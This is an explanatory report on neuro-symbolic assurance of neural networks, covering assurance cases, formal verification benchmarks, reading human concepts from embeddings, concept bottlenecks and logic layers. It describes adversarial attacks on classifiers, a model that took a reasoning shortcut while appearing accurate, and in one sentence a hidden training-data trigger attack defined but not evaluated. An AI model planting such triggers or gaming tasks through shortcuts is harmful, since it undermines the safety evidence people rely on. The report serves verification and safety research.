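# Neuro-symbolic assurance of foundation models: verifying safety-critical AI through human-readable concepts

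## What does it mean to assure a neural network, and why bring in concepts and logic?

Neuro-symbolic assurance is a family of methods for producing evidence about the safety of neural networks. Engineers extract human concepts such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign" from a network, use them as terms in logical rules, and check the rules with software. The methods belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines machine learning with explicit symbolic reasoning. They are meant for machines whose errors can injure people, such as cars, aircraft and medical imaging systems.

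Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because a camera system that suffices for a warehouse robot at walking pace may be unacceptable on a motorway. The justification matters because the developer has to convince someone who did not build the system, usually a regulator or an independent assessor. Developers therefore write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and that others can review. The main claim might be "this shuttle bus is acceptably safe on its campus route in daylight". The developers split it into narrower claims (the bus stops at stop signs, it yields to people on crossings), state the assumptions behind each, and attach test logs, analyses or proofs. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the case, for example by pointing out that the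 tests left out rain or that the route has temporary signs nobody considered.

Testing, proof and runtime monitoring contribute different things to such a case. A test runs the system on chosen inputs and records what happens. It works for a system of any size and can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but it covers only the inputs tried. A proof covers every input in a stated set, but it requires exact definitions of the set and the property to be proved. A runtime monitor checks a system's inputs, internal values or outputs against rules while the system operates. It can catch a failure as it happens, which helps if the system has a safe fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining all three for vehicles, drones and robots. In this scheme, proved constraints guide the tests, and counterexamples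 from tests correct the models used in proofs. During operation, a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified controller when it detects a violation.

It also matters when developers introduce the requirement. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum that starts with networks trained without the requirement, which need outside validation afterwards. Further along, developers impose the requirement as a constraint during training, and at the far end they build it into the architecture. An engineer who adopts somebody else's pretrained model usually has to start with a network of the first kind.

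### Embeddings, foundation models and a little logic

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. An image classifier takes in pixel values, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and returns a score for each class. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, or vector, that represents the image inside the network. This vector is called an embedding. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so embeddings are a natural place to look for concepts. The part of the network that produces the embedding is often called the encoder, and the smaller part that turns the embedding into a decision is often called the head.

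A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Language models are the familiar kind. Vision-language models handle both images and text, and the most important one for this report is CLIP. It converts images and captions into embeddings in the same space, so a program can measure how well the words "a traffic cone" fit a photograph.

A predicate is a statement about an input that is either true or false, such as "x contains a stop sign". An implication joins two predicates, as in "if x contains a stop sign, then the vehicle brakes on x", written stop_sign(x) ⇒ brake(x). By convention, an implication is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false, so an image without a stop sign satisfies the rule whatever the vehicle does. This convention becomes important when a fallible program decides whether there is a sign.

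The words "for all", written ∀, extend a rule from one input to a set D:

∀x ∈ D: stop_sign(x) ⇒ brake(x)

A single counterexample in D refutes this statement. Passing tests can establish it only if they cover all of D, which nobody can do for foundation models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why for language models, which read text as tokens (words or fragments of words). The number of possible inputs of a given length is the vocabulary size raised to the power of that length, and a method that only queries the model from outside must in the worst case try them all. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens.

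### Local robustness, and how a verifier proves it

Researchers have nonetheless proved "for all" statements about networks, and the standard example is local robustness: small changes to one particular input do not change the answer. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a classifier f, a fixed input x\*, a distance d between inputs and a small number ε. The classifier is robust at x\* if

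for all x: d(x\*, x) ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x\*)

An x that breaks the rule is an adversarial example. The inputs within distance ε of x\* form the input region, the set for which the verifier has to prove the property. Even a tiny region contains too many inputs to check one by one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual contest that uses small colour images of 3,072 numbers each. Each number can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness step out of 255. These three options per number give roughly 10^1465 images around each original, all indistinguishable by eye.

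Verifiers reason about the whole region at once instead. In constraint solving, the tool translates the network and the negation of the property into a formula, and a solver searches for an input in the region that changes the answer. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the property holds. Any input it finds is a concrete counterexample. The search is hard because a common type of unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit splits the problem into two cases. A network of 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Solvers can still cope because many units never switch between cases in a small region, and one contradiction can rule out a great many combinations at once.

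Over-approximation avoids most of the case-splitting but is less precise. The tool encloses the input region in a simple shape, such as a box, and computes for each layer a shape guaranteed to contain every value that layer can produce. If the final shape lies entirely within the set of acceptable outputs, every real output is acceptable and the proof is complete. If part of the shape lies outside that set, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the values in that part.

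A toy network shows how this can fail and how tools fix it. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The true output is |x|, which never exceeds 1. A box calculation bounds each unit by 1 but ignores that the two are never positive together, so it gives an upper bound of 2 and cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the region is split at zero, one of the units is always 0 on each half, so the bound drops to 1 and the proof succeeds. This alternation of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound, and the best tools in the 2026 competition run it on graphics processors.

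### Where direct verification stops

One requirement for an autonomous vehicle is that it must brake when a stop sign appears. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a network maps camera images to the commands "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate". Braking is easy to formalise because it means that the output equals "decelerate". Formalising the presence of a stop sign requires a formula over pixel values that is true of every image with a stop sign in it (faded, tilted, half behind a branch, at dusk, near or far) and false of all others. Xie and colleagues point out that anyone who could write that formula could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

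A requirement may read "Always detect pedestrians", while the perception module receives raw pixels. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) calls this mismatch a semantic gap. Local robustness avoids the problem because it only requires the network to give the same answer on nearby inputs. It doesn't require that answer to be right, so a network that ignores every stop sign can be perfectly robust.

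A verifier also needs a definition of D, but nobody knows how to formally specify "images that a car's camera might deliver". In practice, researchers try to prove the property either near a handful of fixed inputs or for all possible inputs. The first approach covers very little. One competition benchmark, for example, considers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The second includes mostly visual noise, and Xie and colleagues note that its counterexamples tend to be images no camera would produce, and so are of little value. As a compromise, some benchmarks use a second network to generate images, such as handwritten digits sheared to varying degrees, and the verifier checks the property across a range of the generator's settings. The proof then holds for the images the generator can produce, but how well these match real images has to be tested empirically.

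The last obstacle is scale, where there has been a good deal of progress. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, on five of that competition's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
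| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifier | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

Verifiers once took anywhere from seconds to days to check one property of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes each. VGG16 is roughly ten thousand times larger. The winning tool proved every property posed about it, but there were only 18, ranging from changes to a single pixel value to changes to all 150,528.

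Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the table are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, yet 77 of their 200 cases were left unresolved. Transformers, the architecture behind language models and most vision-language models, rely on attention, which weighs each part of the input against the others. Its arithmetic is much harder to bound than a ReLU. These models had already been simplified for the benchmark, with only two or three layers and an easier replacement for one standard component. However, the benchmark also excludes cases that a basic method could prove, which raises the share left unresolved.

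One competitor, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer cases. This result calls for caution because ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks counted as incorrect, and the transformer set contains almost no cases with counterexamples, so it can hardly expose a tool that returns "proved" too readily. Eight of the thirteen tools, including ACT, gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Because a bug in a verifier can make its proofs wrong, the organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

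The fourth row, which covers networks that classify real German road signs, is discouraging for the stop-sign example. No tool proved any robustness property about these networks. The winning tool found adversarial examples in 36 of 45 cases. The lack of proofs is therefore partly due to the networks, since no verifier can prove a false property.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier for small colour images that is correct on 84% of test images. On 66%, it is provably correct even if each pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, the corresponding network's figures are 57% and 35%.

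Full language models are further from being verified. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tackles next-token prediction in GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in neighbourhoods of radius 0.002. With one safety multiplier on its error bounds, the method certified 54% of samples, but some of the certificates were wrong. A larger multiplier removed the errors seen in the experiment and lowered the rate to 40%. Because the multiplier was chosen by trial, this is strong numerical evidence rather than proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) obtains solver-checked results at GPT-2 scale for the narrow skill of closing quotation marks, but it verifies a constructed replacement rather than the original model's own mechanism. Hardware is also a limit, because standard tools must hold the network's weights and their own bounding matrices in the memory of one processor. *Scaling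 Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) borrows techniques from large-scale training to spread this load. That will not be enough on its own to verify leading language models, which are larger than GPT-2 by a factor of a thousand or more.

The safeNLP benchmark illustrates another possible approach. A language model converts each sentence into an embedding, the benchmark reduces the embedding to 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses those numbers to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks only the classifier, which makes the problem small enough to solve, and two tools settled all 1,080 cases. However, the proof does not cover the language model, and a counterexample is a point in embedding space that may not correspond to any actual sentence.

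### From pixels to concepts

If nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, a program that already recognises stop signs can stand in for the definition. That is the proposal of Xie and colleagues. They train a second network g to detect stop signs and restate the requirement:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

This is an ordinary constraint on the outputs of two networks, and existing verifiers can work with it. Other researchers obtain the concept from an embedding instead of training a dedicated detector. In a worked example for an experimental NASA rover, Mavridou and colleagues treat "the rover has encountered the cone" as true when CLIP's similarity score between the camera image and a matching caption exceeds 0.4. The dedicated detector and the CLIP similarity score are both concept maps, functions that measure how strongly a named concept is present in an input. A concept predicate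 is a statement built from a concept map that can be used in a formula. It can be either true or false, as in the rover example, or true to a degree.

After the substitution, the formal rule refers only to the output of g, not to stop signs themselves. If g misses a sign, the "if" part is false, so the rule holds even when the vehicle drives on. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This makes both networks less likely to fail on the same images, but g still only approximates what a stop sign is.

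The argument for neuro-symbolic assurance can now be set out as five premises:

1. Safety requirements are about human concepts. People write them in terms of pedestrians, signs, distances and organs.
2. Trained networks hold these concepts in a readable form. Nobody programmed a "stop sign" variable into the network, so the premise is that training produced something equivalent and that a fairly simple function can recover it.
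3. Software can check rules over these concepts, by proof, by testing or during operation.
4. The concepts read out mean what their names say. The predicate called "stop sign" has to follow stop signs, and not red objects or street corners.
5. A checked rule about a component supports a claim about the system. The network may issue the right command, but the vehicle must also have a working camera, enough time and enough grip to stop.

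The first premise is the least contested. Zheng and colleagues observe that requirements such as collision avoidance concern objects, spatial relations and events over time rather than pixels or hidden features. The second and fourth premises are easy to confuse, but one can hold without the other, since a program may recover a clean, stable signal from an embedding and attach the wrong name to it. Zheng and colleagues are blunt about the fifth, saying that even a formally verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to the surrounding system's requirements. A proof supports a safety claim only if all five premises hold.

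Advocates of the approach claim it has five practical benefits. Mavridou and colleagues describe most of them in a paper that offers research ideas and an example workflow but reports no measurements of the benefits.

The most basic benefit is that engineers can write a requirement such as "Brake when a stop sign appears" as a formula that a machine can process. A team can then search a set of these formulas for contradictions before training a network. Requirements also become traceable. An assessor who asks what supports "Always detect pedestrians" can follow links from the English sentence to the predicate, then to the tests or proofs that use it and their results. The same predicates let a team measure whether its test images cover the conditions that matter, such as rain, night or obstacles, without paying people to label every picture.

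Proof becomes more tractable because a rule over an embedding may involve only dozens or hundreds of numbers and a small head, whereas a direct proof has to cover every pixel and the entire network. The safeNLP result gives this some support, but it also shows that the proof leaves out the encoder, which other evidence has to cover.

Concepts can also help to diagnose faults. When a classifier labels an image "truck", an engineer can check whether "metallic" and "rectangular" are also present in the image's embedding. If the label and the concepts are both wrong, the fault is probably in the encoder; if only the label is wrong, the fault is more likely in the head. An imperfect concept map is tolerable for this purpose because a person will look at the image anyway, whereas a proof that uses the same map has no such check.

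Finally, a monitor can use the same rules during operation. It can evaluate the predicates on each camera frame and flag any sequence of frames that violates a requirement, or any image labelled "truck" whose mix of concepts is unlike that of other trucks.

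## How are human concepts obtained from a network?

Premise 2, that trained networks hold human concepts in a readable form, is an empirical claim. Engineers test it by building a tool to read a concept from the network and measuring how often the tool is right. To build one, they can fit a small classifier to one of the network's layers, take a direction from a vision-language model, or train a second network from scratch. They can also avoid the question by using a network designed to predict concepts before it makes any decision.

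### A linear classifier on a hidden layer

The simplest reader needs two sets of images, one with the concept and one without. An engineer runs both through the finished network, records each image's embedding at a chosen layer, and fits a linear model that separates the two sets. The network's own weights stay as they are. For an embedding z, the model computes the score

s(z) = w · z + b

where w holds one learned weight for each number in the embedding and b is a learned constant. Suppose an image has the three-number embedding z = (2, 1, 2), and fitting gave w = (0.5, 1, 1) and b = −3 for "wheels". The score is 0.5×2 + 1×1 + 1×2 − 3 = 1. It is above zero, so the concept counts as present. A logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns this score into 0.73 for anyone who needs a graded truth value.

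The embeddings with a score of exactly zero form a flat surface, and every embedding on one side of it counts as "wheels". The concept is therefore a half-space, a region defined by one linear inequality, and solvers handle such inequalities well. The weights w also give the direction in which the concept grows stronger, which researchers call a concept vector.

*Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), a position paper without experiments, argues that linear models are a good compromise between single neurons and larger models for reading concepts from a network. Single neurons are too crude because networks tend to spread a concept over many of them, and larger models are harder to interpret. A powerful model could also learn to find wheels in almost any record of the image, including the raw pixels, so its success would be weak evidence about what the network had learned.

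The method needs access to the network's internal values and labelled examples for every concept, though the set of examples can be small. The classifier must also be applied to the right layer. Dankworth and Schwalbe note that simple visual concepts may appear in early layers and fade in later ones, so "red" and "stop sign" may need classifiers at different layers. A failed classifier is therefore evidence against premise 2 only for that concept at that layer.

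These methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in their embeddings. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* that concepts can be entangled and that a given concept may have no corresponding direction.

### Text directions and a map between embeddings

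Labelling images becomes expensive when the requirements mention dozens of concepts. CLIP offers a way around this because its training placed images close to their captions. Mangal and colleagues write several captions for a concept ("a photo of a metallic object" and so on), convert each into an embedding with CLIP's text encoder, and average the results. The average is the concept vector c. The concept's strength in an image with embedding z is the cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length:

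cos(z, c) = (z · c) / (‖z‖ ‖c‖)

If z = (2, 1, 2) is now the CLIP embedding of a picture of a truck, and the embeddings of the captions for "wheels" average to (1, 2, 2), both vectors have length 3 and their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. The score is therefore 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. If "wings" has the vector (−2, 1, 2), its score is 1/9, or about 0.11. Wheels are more strongly present than wings, as they should be in a picture of a truck.

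Such comparisons are safer than absolute thresholds. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate cones of the shared space, a mismatch known as the modality gap. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this gap by subtracting the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every concept. The subtraction shifts all the scores, so a threshold such as the 0.4 in the rover example is meaningful only for one way of preparing the embeddings.

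So far this reads concepts from CLIP. The network that needs assurance is often a different one that was never trained on text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple map can connect the two. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x in the network under study and g(x) its embedding in CLIP. The map multiplies f(x) by a matrix M and adds a vector d, which makes it affine, and training picks the M and d that minimise the average squared error over a set of images D:

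minimise over M, d: (1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} ‖M f(x) + d − g(x)‖²

Fitting the map is ordinary least-squares regression, with one regression for each number in CLIP's embedding. It needs images but no labels, and neither network changes. The strength of a concept in the network under study is cos(M f(x) + d, c). Once the map exists, adding a concept requires only a few captions.

Moayeri and colleagues kept the map affine because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the representations it converts. About a fifth of the training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was roughly enough to fit it. When they fitted the map for classification accuracy instead of squared error, it did about 5 percentage points better on tasks close to ImageNet but about 11 points worse on unrelated ones, presumably because it discarded information that was not needed to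 tell the training classes apart.

Their results are some of the best evidence for premise 2. Vision transformers trained without class labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, using only the map and the category names. On digits, most networks barely beat guessing, and CLIP struggled too. Most networks recognised plain colour swatches better than CLIP did, but when the team read attributes of objects in photographs, colours were the least reliable and object parts the most reliable.

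Caption-based directions are less reliable for some concepts, including those needed to describe a stop sign. Dankworth and Schwalbe object that these directions are imprecise for words whose visual difference is small, such as "circle" and "octagon". When Moayeri and colleagues searched for images with phrases such as "not indoors", they found that CLIP's text encoder often failed to account for negation. They got better results by scoring "orange", "cat" and "indoors" separately and combining the scores with logical rules outside the model.

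The map is imperfect. Mangal and colleagues fitted one from ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes such as truck and plane, to CLIP. On test images, it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. Orderings such as "wheels stronger than wings" held for most pictures of trucks, except where they involved the concept "text". ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as "ship", while CLIP classified it as "plane". ResNet18's embedding of the photograph was also closest to "ship" after being mapped into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces do not fully match. But an assessor arguably wants the map to preserve such errors, since the purpose is to read ResNet18's embedding with its errors included.

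Mapping can distort concepts more when the two embeddings differ in size. Canizales and colleagues mapped embeddings to CLIP and back, then used linear classifiers trained on labelled images to measure how well the concepts were preserved. For ResNet18, the strength of "horns" in a set of test images fell from 0.77 to 0.65. For VGG19, whose embedding has 4,096 numbers compared with CLIP's 512, it fell from 0.99 to 0.44, while "wings" rose from zero to 0.33.

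Someone must also choose the vocabulary of concepts. Canizales and colleagues started from the 13,000 most frequent words in a collection of photo captions and cut them to 1,500 by removing function words and near-synonyms. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same least-squares map but has a language model and a vision-language model propose candidate descriptions for each image. To test whether a list is rich enough, Canizales and colleagues remove every listed concept from an image's embedding and rerun the final layers. If the prediction stays the same, the network relies on something missing from the list.

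### A separate network for the concept

Xie and colleagues train a stop-sign detector g alongside the driving network f, and g does not use f's embedding. The detector needs its own labelled training set and training run, and a proof about the pair must include both networks. But g works when f's internals are unavailable for testing, and different teams can share it. Xie and colleagues imagine public repositories of such networks, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV supplying them as part of certification.

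Dankworth and Schwalbe consider it a drawback that the detector is not connected to what f has learned. The detector indeed provides no evidence for premise 2, because it can recognise stop signs perfectly even if f does not represent them at all. But the separation is useful for safety. If f's encoder fails to represent a faded sign, a reader attached to f's embedding will probably miss it too, whereas a separate detector is more likely to expose the failure.

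### Networks that decide from concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of concepts from the image and then computes the class from those predictions alone, usually with a single linear layer. If concept i has score c_i and weight w_i for the class "truck", it contributes w_i × c_i to the truck score, so anyone can calculate how much "wheels" or "metallic" contributed to a decision.

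The usual obstacle is that training requires concept labels as well as class labels. Moayeri and colleagues avoided the need for concept labels by using caption directions. They mapped the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 into CLIP's space, computed each image's similarity to 28 attributes, and trained one linear layer to predict ten classes from those 28 numbers. This classifier was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that received the true attribute labels.

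Engineers like this design because they can see which concepts led to an error, which would take an investigation with an ordinary classifier. In one case, the model labelled a truck as a ship, and the concept that most influenced the decision was "blue". Ships usually appear with blue water and sky, and this truck stood under a blue sky.

The similarity scores were only moderately good at detecting the attributes. On average, an image with an attribute outscored an image without it about 80% of the time. Yet a classifier built on these scores nearly matched one built on perfect labels, which suggests that the scores carry information beyond the attributes they are named after.

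### Logic programs and constraint layers

A designer can also replace the final layer with a program. The network predicts symbols, such as the digits in two handwritten images, and the program computes the answer, such as their sum. Scallop, a programming language and library for this purpose, extends the database language Datalog with probabilities.

Suppose each digit can be 0, 1 or 2. The network gives the first image probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for these values, and the second image 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Three combinations add up to 2:

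- 0 and 2, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- 1 and 1, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- 2 and 0, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The answer "2" therefore has probability 0.30. Each combination is a proof of the answer, and because the number of proofs grows rapidly in larger problems, Scallop keeps only the k most likely ones. With k = 1, it would return 0.21. The calculation consists of products and sums, so the training procedure can compute how to change each digit probability to make the correct answer more likely. Training needs a label only for the sum, not for the digits. Leaving the digits unlabelled saves a lot of work, but it also means that nothing directly forces the symbol "1" to mean the digit one.

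Other designs keep an ordinary network and impose rules on its outputs. One way is to penalise rule-breaking during training. Fuzzy logic makes this possible by extending "and", "or" and "not" to values between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is "red and octagonal implies stop sign", and the network scores "red" at 0.9, "octagonal" at 0.8 and "stop sign" at 0.3. Under the product version of fuzzy logic, "red and octagonal" has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the whole rule has the value 1 − 0.72 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.5. Training can push this value towards 1. According to *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (2025), such penalties do not guarantee that the trained network obeys the rule, whereas constraints built into the architecture can.

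A constraint-enforcing layer guarantees that a network's outputs satisfy the constraints by correcting those that don't. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes one such layer, CCN+. The designer puts the output variables in a fixed order, and the layer rewrites each constraint as a rule that restricts a later variable based on earlier ones. For example, "not a cat, or an animal" becomes "cat implies animal". The layer also derives the rules that follow indirectly, so that a choice made early in the order never leaves a later variable without a permitted value. During use, it corrects any predictions that break a rule. If the network predicts "cat" but not "animal", the layer switches "animal" on.

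Projection layers adjust the output as a whole so that it satisfies every constraint. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) guarantees compliance with mixed logical and numerical rules whenever some output can satisfy them all. It was tested on a synthetic cooling problem and on classifying cells by their active genes. Rules improved predictions when training data were scarce, but there was a trade-off between tight constraints and accuracy. *Casper* (2026) aims to provide the guarantee at scale, with no engineering for each new problem beyond writing down the constraints.

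These layers guarantee only that the network's outputs are consistent with the rules. If a network detects no red, no octagon and no stop sign in a photograph of a stop sign, its outputs break no rule, so the layer corrects nothing.

### Reading out or building in

The table compares what each approach asks of an engineer.

| Approach | Labels | Access | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Some images per concept | Hidden layers | One small linear model |
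| Text direction and affine map | None, only captions | One embedding layer | One linear map |
| Separate network | A full training set for the concept | Outputs for tests, weights for proofs | A new network |
| Concept bottleneck | Classes and usually concepts | Control of the design | The whole network, or two linear layers if captions replace concept labels |
| Logic program on top | Final answers, plus written rules | Control of the design | The whole network |
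| Constraint layer | Outputs, plus written rules | Control of the outputs | Usually together with the network |

For a team that adopts somebody else's foundation model, reading concepts out of the trained network is often the only affordable choice. It also makes concepts easier to add later. Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that developers may not know every relevant property at training time, because the specification has gaps or the system later moves to a new domain. Training a linear classifier for a new property takes far less work than training a new bottleneck.

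A concept can be present in an embedding without affecting the decision, so reading it out does not show that the classifier uses it. A classifier might recognise trucks by the road under them even though its embedding also records wheels. Canizales and colleagues test for this by erasing the concept and checking whether the prediction changes. In the three-number example, erasing "wheels" means subtracting the part of (2, 1, 2) that points along (1, 2, 2). This leaves roughly (1.11, −0.78, 0.22), whose similarity to "wheels" is zero. But its similarity to "wings" also changes, from 0.11 to −0.62, because the two concept vectors are not at right angles. They therefore propose looking for the smallest change that sets one concept's score to zero and leaves the other scores unchanged.

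Erasure can also be incomplete. In one check, the team erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapped the result back to the original network. A linear classifier trained on labelled images still scored "wheels" at 0.79, down from 0.92. The check counts as passed because the score fell, but the caption direction seems to have captured only part of what the labelled images did.

A bottleneck ensures by construction that the decision is computed only from the concepts, but not that it satisfies any safety requirement. Assurances are one of the four RAIL principles of Chiatti and colleagues, along with reasoning, interfacing and learning. On their spectrum of assurances, a plain bottleneck arguably belongs at the bottom, among networks trained without requirements. Fuzzy-logic penalties are in the middle, as are "shield" layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability, such as those that make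 a language model's output follow a given grammar. Systems verified by design are at the top. Chiatti and colleagues credit AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, with strong assurances because the proof language Lean guarantees that its proofs are correct. The top of the spectrum is hard to reach for perception, largely because road scenes have no equivalent of Lean.

### Does built-in logic make a network more robust?

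Many researchers expect networks with explicit logic to be more trustworthy, but few had measured it on several criteria at once. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, compared Scallop programs with ordinary networks that used the same underlying image or audio model. The tasks were:

- adding two, three or five handwritten digits, or counting how many of them are a 3 or a 4
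- classifying small photographs into ten classes through 11 concepts such as "has wheels"
- identifying leaves by shape, margin and texture
- deciding whether a path connects two dots (the Pathfinder task)
- recognising 13 spoken words through their phonemes, the individual sounds of speech

For the digit, photograph and leaf tasks, the team applied 15 to 19 types of corruption, such as fog, blur and rotation. In every task, it also ran attacks that searched for tiny input changes that cause errors, using full knowledge of the model, including its symbolic part. The table gives the results for Scallop with k = 3. "Lost" is the share of the original accuracy that disappeared.

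| Task | Accuracy: network / with logic | Lost to attack: network / with logic | Lost to corruption: network / with logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 digits | 97.5% / 97.8% | 18% / 7% | 48% / 35% |
| Sum of 5 digits | 28.3% / 96.3% | 99% / 10% | 58% / 48% |
| Count of 3s and 4s, 5 digits | 97.5% / 98.1% | 31% / 9% | 28% / 15% |
| Small photographs | 77.2% / 71.3% | 97% / 94% | 20% / 19% |
| Leaves | 86.3% / 81.8% | 60% / 71% | 30% / 30% |
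| Pathfinder | 72.6% / 73.4% | 71% / 99% | – |
| Spoken words | 86.2% / 84.8% | 66% / 87% | – |

One of the four conclusions Richards and colleagues draw is that logic helps when the task contains a known operation, such as addition, and there are many inputs. The counting task is the most convincing evidence, because both models were almost equally accurate on clean images but the attacks did over three times as much damage to the ordinary network. That network had to learn counting from examples, which gave the attacker a second target. The striking result for five-digit sums is less informative about robustness, since the ordinary network never learned the task.

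Concept rules for classification brought no such benefit. On the photographs, the rules lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and attacks removed almost all of both models' accuracy. The rules may be partly responsible, because they separate cats from dogs only by "has retractable claws" and deer from horses only by "has antlers". A cat's claws are barely visible in a picture 32 pixels wide, and many deer have no antlers.

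On Pathfinder, the logic version matched the ordinary network's accuracy. But when the team plotted the symbols, they showed that the model had not traced any paths. It switched a single dot on or off in the same pattern for every image. This is a reasoning shortcut, and the model failed almost completely under attack. Anyone who had looked only at accuracy might have chosen the logic version. Readable symbols have the advantage of making such a problem visible, but only if someone inspects them.

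Changing the number of proofs that Scallop considers when it runs a trained model made little or no difference to any measure. Logic also did not generally make up for a lack of data. With 5% of the training set, it raised accuracy on three-digit sums from 18% to 92% but lowered accuracy on the photographs from 41% to 30%. Richards and colleagues conclude that logic reduces the need for data only for known operations where some answers are much rarer than others.

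One encouraging result was on speech, where the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers shrank from 6.5 points to 2.6 with k = 20. With k = 3, however, the gap grew to 11.2 points. The study also defines an attack in which someone plants a hidden trigger in the training data, but reports no results for it. All the models were small and the datasets academic, so the results provide little evidence about how logic would affect a large foundation model.

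Scallop requires designers to write the rules in its own language so that training can differentiate through them. *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (2024) introduced ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend), which lets designers use any ordinary code because it only needs to run the program. The network infers probabilities for the symbols, and ISED samples combinations of symbols from these probabilities and runs the program on each one. Each run yields a small rule, such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the answer is 3". ISED uses these rules to estimate how the probabilities should change, then updates the network.

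In *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report, Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025) tested ISED on two collections of aircraft images. Its accuracy was 89.7% on the first, against 92.1% for an ordinary network, and 91.1% on the second, against 92.5%. ISED therefore made about 30% more errors on the first collection and nearly 20% more on the second, but it lets an analyst trace a wrong answer back to the attribute that the network misidentified.

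Ly and colleagues also built a pipeline that generates the model's architecture and the table of attributes for each class from a plain-English description. This removes much of the manual work that has limited such models. But it also moves some of the risk into the table, where a wrong entry becomes a wrong rule that the model applies, so an assessor would need to review the table as part of the evidence.

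## What can be proved about a network once concepts are predicates?

Premise 3 holds that software can check rules over concepts. Two methods try to prove such rules, which is the strongest form of checking. Con_spec, a specification language by Mangal and colleagues, reads concepts from the network's own embedding and is used to prove rules about the network's final layers. NESAL, a language by Xie and colleagues, uses a separate network for each concept and is used to prove rules about the combined networks. With either method, the result depends heavily on the concept map and input region the user chooses.

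### Comparing the strength of concepts

Con_spec has two basic predicates. The predicate predict(x, c) is true when the classifier gives class c the highest score for input x. The predicate con₁ > con₂ is true when con₁ is more strongly present in x than con₂. Users combine these with "not", "and" and "or", which are enough to build an implication such as

predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

This requires "wheels" to be stronger than "ears" in the embedding whenever the network answers "truck".

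The language also has a shorthand for "x has this concept", hasCon(x, con), which is true when the concept is stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this would prevent an image from having two concepts at once, since each would have to be stronger than the other. A rule that begins "if x has 'metallic' and x has 'wheels'" would then hold for every image because its "if" part could never be true. In practice, Mangal and colleagues therefore compare a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image, such as ears or wings for a truck.

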